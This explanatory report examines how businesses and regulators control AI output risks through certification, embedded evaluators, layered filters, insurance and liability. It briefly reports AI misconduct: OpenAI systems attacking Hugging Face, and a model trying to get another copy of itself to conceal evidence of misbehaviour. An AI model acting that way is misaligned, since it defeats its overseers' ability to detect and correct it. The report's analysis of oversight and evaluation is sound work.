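ISO/IEC 42001 certifies how a company manages its AI systems, so a useful study would compare the AI outputs of similar companies with and without the certificate. The standard dates only from December 2023, so there has been little time for such a study, and it is unclear whether anyone has done one. Research on older ISO management standards offers an analogy, though factory emissions are much easier to measure than chatbot mistakes.

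The evidence on quality management is encouraging but mixed. A 2010 study of nearly 1,000 Californian companies by David Levine and Michael Toffel compared adopters of ISO 9001, the quality management standard, with similar companies that had not adopted it. The adopters were more likely to survive, and their sales and employment grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. Companies that were already improving may have been more likely to seek a certificate, and comparing them with similar companies can reduce this bias but not remove it.

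Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash studied more than 3,000 American facilities that the Clean Air Act regulates as major sources of pollution. In 2005 they reported that facilities certified to ISO 14001, the environmental standard, had reduced their emissions more than others, even after accounting for each facility's earlier record. This is the best support for the idea that a process standard can improve results it doesn't specify. But these facilities had to report their emissions to regulators. AI providers rarely publish comparable figures for bad outputs, so a certified provider's failure to improve would be harder to notice.

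Much of the research on ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, measures profits and share prices. These can rise because customers trust the certificate, even if certified companies lose as much data as others.

An audit is also less reliable when the audited company chooses and pays the auditor, as is normal for ISO certificates. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in a two-year experiment, published in 2013, on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual arrangement, auditors regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. The researchers assigned other auditors to plants at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants they audited cut their pollution. AI certifiers have a similar commercial reason to keep their clients happy,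 though they are not necessarily as lax as Gujarat's auditors.

### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI have recently let outside assessors work inside the companies. Both promised deeper access in September 2026, after OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught that incident, because it arose much earlier in development.

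Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". Six METR staff have company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto the evaluators' conclusions, Boero reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

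OpenAI followed in November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their access is narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its arrangement is "not comparable" to an employee's.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like, including internal tools | A handful of models, selected alignment tests and past transcripts, for six weeks from early December |
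| Payment from the company | None for METR's November report, apart from free use of the models | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs |
| Publication | No company veto | Transluce controls its report but can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Redaction | Anthropic can remove non-public information | OpenAI can request removal of non-public information |
| Disclosure of limits | METR can say whether redactions affected its findings | Transluce can do the same |

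Apollo has six evaluators at OpenAI for four months, which is more time than Transluce has. But according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the programme falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised.

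*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A short delay is sensible when a finding could help an attacker, but a long one would leave customers using a system with a known fault.

METR's first results from Anthropic show what assessors can add to a certificate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes eleven weeks of work from August, with about fifteen staff interviews and a review of internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. A certificate shows only that a company met the standard's requirements,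 and the public would not normally learn from it that an auditor disagreed with one of the company's judgements.

Redaction weakens that advantage. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. A British parliamentary committee later asked about the redactions, and Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland replied on December 4 in a letter titled *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White refused to supply the missing material because it could help competitors, but accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify. The public therefore has to trust METR, although it no longer has to rely on Anthropic alone.

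Assessors also lack an agreed list of things to check. OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, and Cotra warns that companies rarely make safety claims that an outsider could verify. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific claims and assessors publicly try to confirm or refute them. These programmes mostly concern severe risks, such as a model deceiving its developers, so assessors are unlikely to discover that the furniture shop's chatbot gives the wrong returns period.

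### Comparing suppliers and tracing failures

Standards remain useful despite many of these objections, because buyers need to compare products as well as predict how often each will fail. Suppose two suppliers take the same hidden test of 12,000 prompts, and one model breaks the rules 24 times and the other 60 times. Chance alone would produce a gap this large in fewer than one in a thousand such comparisons. The shop can't infer how often either model will fail with its own customers, but it has a reason to prefer the first. If each supplier wrote its own test, the shop could not tell whether the better score came from a better model or from easier questions. Even with a shared test, the comparison can still mislead if only one supplier trained its model on the practice prompts.

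Records help after something has gone wrong. If the chatbot starts promising 30-day returns, the shop can use dated records of model versions, test results and source documents to check whether the fault began with the supplier's latest update or with an old returns page the shop forgot to delete. In a real case described in METR's review of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI monitored the model's use inside the company and found incidents, including some in which the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. OpenAI shared these incidents with METR, which could then consider them alongside its unreliable test scores.

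## How do the controls work together, and how should one choose among them?

Every control described so far lets some bad outputs through, so most businesses use several. The value of adding another depends less on how many bad outputs it catches in total than on how many it catches that the others miss.

### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose the furniture shop's classifier misses 5 of every 100 forbidden outputs. The shop adds a judge model that its vendor says catches 90% of forbidden outputs. If the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's, it catches 90% of those 5, and on average 0.5 in 100 reaches a customer. If the two tend to miss the same outputs, the judge might catch only 40% of the 5, and 3 in 100 would reach a customer.

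Both outcomes are consistent with the vendor's figure. A judge that catches 90% misses 10 outputs in 100, and what matters is how many of those 10 the classifier has missed too. In general,

share that passes both = m × (1 − c)

where m is the classifier's miss rate and c is the share of the classifier's misses that the judge catches. To estimate c, the shop has to test the judge on outputs that got past the classifier. The vendor's general test can't supply that number.

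Two filters together wrongly block more permitted outputs when their mistakes are independent. If each wrongly blocks 1% of permitted outputs and either can block alone, together they block 1.99%, compared with 1% if they make exactly the same mistakes.

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers avoid some of this drawback by averaging the scores of a probe and a classifier. This pair stopped more recorded attacks than two classifiers did. Cunningham and colleagues compared how the systems ranked about 7,000 exchanges from those attacks and found that the rankings of a probe and a classifier were less similar than those of two classifiers, although all were trained on the same kind of data. The researchers set every system to refuse 0.1% of a sample of ordinary conversations, so the better result did not come from blocking more.

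The weights for each pair were chosen on the same data used for the comparison, which makes the results look slightly better than they should, though equal weights worked nearly as well. A larger limitation is that the test used recorded attacks. Someone attacking the combined system would search for text that gets past both parts, so among successful attacks, the two parts' misses would overlap more than they did in the test.

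Layers can also fail together because they rely on the same information. If last year's returns page is still in the shop's collection, a judge that checks replies against it will approve a reply that gives the wrong returns period. Code that takes the period from the shop's order system would catch the error, unless someone had entered the wrong period there too.

### Legal terms that depend on technical controls

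Contracts and codes can determine which controls a business keeps. Microsoft's copyright indemnity lapses if a customer switches off required filters. Under the EU's code for general-purpose models, providers are expected to have both technical safeguards against copied text and terms that forbid infringement. In each case, a legal consequence gives the company a reason to maintain a technical control, which in turn makes the legal promise easier to keep.

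Insurance can create the same link. AIUC-1 is a certification for AI agents, which can take actions as well as write text. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), the startup behind it, launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors (Fortune, 2025). Certified companies can get insurance against some of the failures the standard is meant to prevent.

AIUC-1 has 51 requirements under six principles: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society (Stan, 2026, *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance*). Each requirement needs a written policy, a technical implementation, an operating process and quarterly testing by outsiders who try to break the system. For example, a company must filter inputs in real time and stop its agents from acting beyond their authority (CompliancePoint, *What is AIUC-1*).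 It must also appoint outside experts to test for hallucinations at least every three months (myctrl.tools, *Third-party testing for hallucinations*).

ElevenLabs (2026) was the first company with a policy backed by AIUC-1, announcing in February that its voice agents were insured. The agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. ElevenLabs says businesses can now insure against risks such as an agent giving a customer incorrect information, which is close to the furniture shop's problem. The announcement doesn't give the policy's price, or the limits and exclusions that determine whether a particular customer's loss would be covered. In August 2026, Lovable became the first platform for AI coding agents to earn the AIUC-1 certificate, with cover through the insurance market Lloyd's of London.

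AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, submitted to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, gives a hypothetical example of how the certification applies when an agent tries to issue an unauthorised refund. The business should have configured which payment tools the agent may use, limited the number or size of transactions, and logged every command. It can also require a person to approve sensitive actions. An independent tester then tries to make the agent exceed its authority. These controls would work well on a refund command, but they would not stop the chatbot from promising a refund in writing. The hallucination tests are more relevant to such promises.

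AIUC also argues that testing the underlying model alone can't show whether a particular product is under control. It wants businesses to reassess a system after changes to the model, the instructions or the documents it searches. By that reasoning, a shop can't rely entirely on its supplier's certificate. ElevenLabs says agents built on its platform are up to 75% of the way to certification, and that one customer completed the rest in four weeks.

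Stan considers insurance a more concrete form of accountability than a voluntary code, because an insurer loses money if the controls fail. Zeltser is more cautious in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, because AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Outside auditors, such as Schellman and BSI, review policies and evidence, but the vendor picks its auditor and decides which agent to certify. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies similarly paid the agencies that rated their debt, which contributed to inflated ratings.

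AIUC's founders respond that losses on badly tested agents would fall on AIUC itself. This gives AIUC a reason to test agents well, but the strength of that incentive depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears rather than the insurers behind it. The incentive also takes time to work, since an insurer learns that its tests were too easy only after customers have made claims. Until there is a claims record, Zeltser sensibly advises buyers to find out which agent, model version and tools the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly test.

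### How Singapore's banks combine controls

The handbook from the Association of Banks in Singapore describes a combination of nine controls for a whole sector. One of them, governance and training, applies to every risk. The table lists the main controls for each of the handbook's ten risks, based on its descriptions. Red teaming means having testers deliberately provoke bad outputs, and customising a model includes fine-tuning it or giving it documents to search.

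| Risk | Main controls |
|---|---|
| Invented facts | Filters, customised model, prompt design, monitoring, user feedback |
| Inaccurate answers | Customised model, monitoring, human review |
| Overconfident answers | Filters, customised model, user feedback |
| Toxic or offensive text | Filters, customised model, prompt design, red teaming, monitoring |
| Biased or unrepresentative data | Filters, customised model, prompt design |
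| Failures under unexpected use | Customised model, red teaming, monitoring |
| Too little human oversight | Human review |
| No means of feedback or redress | User feedback |
| Staff unaware of the risks | Training |
| Poor oversight of models and their uses | Governance rules |

The ninth control, notices telling users that a text is AI-written and may be wrong, supports several of these. The handbook rates filters, prompt design, feedback and notices as the easiest to implement and customising a model as the hardest, so it reserves customisation for the riskiest uses. The level of human review also depends on the stakes. If a system only directs people to the right form, an employee might check it periodically, while reimbursement approvals may need much closer review. The handbook advises against deploying a system when the use isn't valuable enough to justify the controls it needs.

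A long row in the table doesn't necessarily mean strong protection. The handbook allows the main model to check its own outputs if that works well enough and saves money. But a model that wrongly gives the returns period as 30 days is likely to approve a reply containing the same error, so this second layer might catch 40% of the remaining errors instead of 90%. A bank should measure how much the check adds before counting it as a separate layer.

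The handbook also leaves several issues to other groups: data leaks, the accountability of outside suppliers, the lack of copyright protection for outputs and the location of data processing. A bank that followed it closely would still need to negotiate warranties, indemnities and liability caps with its model provider.

### When to rely on liability and when on rules

A government can make companies pay for harm after it happens or make them follow safety rules beforehand. The economist Steven Shavell set out four criteria for choosing between the two in a 1984 paper, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*:

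- **Knowledge.** If companies understand the risks and precautions better than a regulator does, liability lets them choose the precautions. If the regulator knows more, rules work better.
- **Ability to pay.** A company that can't pay for all the harm it might cause has too little reason to prevent it.
- **Chance of a lawsuit.** Liability also deters too little when victims are unlikely to sue, for instance because each loses a small amount or can't prove who caused the harm.
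- **Administrative cost.** Lawsuits cost money mainly when harm occurs, whereas a regulator has to supervise companies that never harm anyone.

The second and third criteria can be put in a formula. If p is the chance of harm, s the chance that a victim sues and wins, H the size of the harm and A the company's assets, then

expected payment = p × s × (the smaller of H and A)

The further the payment falls below the expected harm, p × H, the weaker the case for relying on liability alone. Shavell concluded that society should often use both liability and regulation, and that following the rules should not automatically free a company from liability. Otherwise a company would have no reason to take a precaution that the regulator had overlooked.

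Shavell's criteria mainly concern harm to strangers. The shop and its provider also have to divide responsibility between themselves, and the theory of incomplete contracts is useful for this. Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore developed it from the 1980s onwards. It starts from the premise that no contract can cover every situation, because some events are impossible to foresee, some would cost too much to write down, and others are obvious to both parties but hard to prove in court. A contract therefore has to settle who decides when something happens that it doesn't mention. Economists call the right to make that decision a residual right of control.

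Generative models are an extreme case, because the parties can't list the outputs in advance. In 2018, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield similarly compared the goals that developers give AI systems to incomplete contracts. The theory suggests that the shop should bargain for rights as well as promises. Useful rights would let it get notice before the provider changes the model, keep using the old version for a time, see the logs and suspend the chatbot without a penalty.

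The theory also predicts that people invest too little when someone else can later take advantage of the investment. If the shop spends $50,000 fitting its tests and documents to one provider's model, the provider can raise its price, because the shop would have to spend that money again to switch. A shop that expects this may spend less on testing. Agreeing on a price for several years, or writing tests that work with any provider's model, would reduce the problem.

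### A refund, a song and a weapon

The best mix of controls differs widely between a false refund promise, a copied song and help with a weapon.

| | Wrong refund promise | Reproduced song | Weapons information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows the risk best | The shop | The provider and the rights holder | Providers and government specialists, each in part |
| Can the company pay? | Usually | A large provider usually can | Not for a catastrophe |
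| Would a victim sue? | Seldom | Often | Perhaps, but the link would be hard to prove |
| Cost of supervision | High for many small shops | Moderate | Low relative to the harm, with few leading providers |

**The refund promise.** The shop knows its own returns policy far better than any regulator could, and it can afford to refund a lamp. But few customers will sue over $120. Suppose the chatbot makes 100 false promises a year, which cost customers $12,000, and a $5,000 safeguard would prevent 90% of them. The safeguard would save customers $10,800, but if only one customer in twenty obtains a refund, it would save the shop just $540, so the shop has no financial reason to buy it. A cheap complaints process or a policy of honouring every promise would bring the shop's costs closer to its customers' losses.

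The technical remedy is also cheap, because the shop can have ordinary software look up the order and calculate the refund. The shop's contract with the provider matters less. They could agree on an accuracy test, but they would struggle to prove whose mistake caused a single wrong sentence when the shop wrote the instructions and supplied the returns page. A strict general filter would add little, since a false refund promise looks much like a true one.

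Liability is more effective in the case of the song. Music publishers and collecting societies know which songs they own, can test a chatbot themselves and have the money to sue, as GEMA and the American publishers did. A large provider can pay damages and is best placed to prevent copying, because it chose the training data and can compare outputs with protected text. The shop can do neither, so it makes sense for the provider to indemnify the shop.

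An indemnity also suits an incomplete contract. The parties don't have to predict which song the model might copy, because a third party's lawsuit triggers the indemnity and is easy to verify. The contract must still settle who controls the defence and which filters the shop must keep on. For claims that fall outside the indemnity, a business may be able to buy insurance. *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage* (McGee, 2026) reports that the insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to its intellectual property policy in September 2026, following its competitor Beazley. The arrangement works less well when a hobbyist with few assets runs an open-weight model, since there may be no provider to give an indemnity and no defendant able to pay damages.

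In the weapon case, almost every criterion favours acting before the harm. Suppose a safeguard costs $200 million a year and halves the annual chance of a $500 billion disaster from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000. It prevents an expected $250 million of harm a year, so it is worth having. But a provider with $50 billion in assets can't pay more than that in damages, so the safeguard saves it at most an expected $25 million a year. If victims had only an even chance of proving that the chatbot's help made the difference, the saving would fall to $12.5 million. These numbers are invented, but the gap between the harm prevented and the provider's saving remains whenever the possible harm is much larger than the provider's assets.

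Contracts add little protection against a planned attack, because the attacker will ignore the terms and the victims never signed them. The better combination is to remove dangerous training data where that works, run several filters whose errors differ, monitor accounts and have outside specialists test the system before release. Wrongly blocking a few chemists is acceptable given the risk of an attack, but similar over-blocking would not be acceptable for low-risk topics such as furniture.

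The knowledge criterion still limits what rules should specify. A government may know more about weapons, but the provider knows more about its model, and the methods change quickly. A rule requiring a particular filter could soon be out of date. A requirement to meet a stated level of protection and give independent testers access would let the provider improve its methods.

### When each party relies on another

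One objection to layered controls is that they make everyone less careful. The provider expects the shop to filter replies, the shop assumes the provider already has, and an employee who reviews the replies trusts both.

The psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané found a similar effect among bystanders in 1968. Participants heard what they believed was another student having a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. Software reviewers have a similar incentive to leave the problem to someone else, although their work is very different from a laboratory emergency.

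This could make two controls worse than one. Suppose an attentive employee catches 90% of the 5 bad outputs that the classifier misses, leaving 0.5. If the employee trusts the classifier and catches only 40%, 3 remain, which is still better than having no reviewer. But if the shop also neglects the classifier because someone is checking, and its misses rise from 5 to 15, the inattentive employee lets through 9, more than the 5 that a well-kept classifier would miss on its own.

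Amer and colleagues argue that dividing up the work must not remove anyone's responsibility for it. They draw on the concept of "agency laundering", in which an organisation uses technology to obscure who is responsible for a decision, and the "moral crumple zone", the anthropologist Madeleine Elish's term for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. An employee with ten seconds to approve each reply and no power to stop the chatbot is in that zone. Amer and colleagues think an overseer needs enough information, time and authority to question or refuse an output.

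The objection is a good reason to manage the layers differently, but not to rely on only one. The shop can name one person who answers for false refund promises, whichever layer failed. It can also measure each layer separately, for instance by slipping known bad replies into the employee's queue and counting how many get through. Contracts can state which filters the provider runs and which it leaves to the shop. Liability rules should not let every party escape by blaming another, because that would encourage the neglect the objection is about.

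### Users who move to less controlled models

Strict controls may also drive people to models with fewer safeguards. Whether this cancels the benefit depends on how many people move and how much help they get elsewhere. If a share d of blocked users switch, and the other model is q times as useful to them, each blocked harmful request prevents

1 − d × q

of the harm it would have done. Suppose a filter blocks 95 of 100 harmful requests, half of those users switch, and the alternative is 30% as useful. The remaining harm is 5 + 95 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 19% of what it would be with no filter. If 90% switch to a model that is 90% as useful, about 82% remains. The filter still helps, but far less than its catch rate suggests.

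The objection is therefore stronger for some subjects than for others. In hacking, blocked users already have a good alternative, since the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro kept most of its ability after Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks. For biological weapons, there is evidence that filtering training data removes precise knowledge, so alternatives could be less useful if their developers filter too. But nobody has good figures for d, because a provider can't see where its blocked users go.

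Research on social media offers an imperfect comparison. In 2021, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues reported on two communities that moved to their own websites after Reddit restricted or banned them. Both became less active and attracted fewer newcomers, but posts in one of them showed more signs of hostility and radicalisation. The trouble of moving apparently discourages many people, but those who do move may become harder to influence.

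The objection is stronger when it concerns people with legitimate requests. A security tester whose work a filter keeps blocking has good reason to switch to an open-weight model, and the provider then loses an honest customer without preventing any harm. Similarly, if the furniture shop's approved chatbot refuses to summarise complaints that contain swear words, employees may paste them into personal accounts on another service, where the shop has no logs, no filter and no contract that protects its customers' data. Loosening that filter could make the shop safer. For riskier subjects, a provider can verify professional users and give them broader access, or pass their requests to a weaker model instead of refusing, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.
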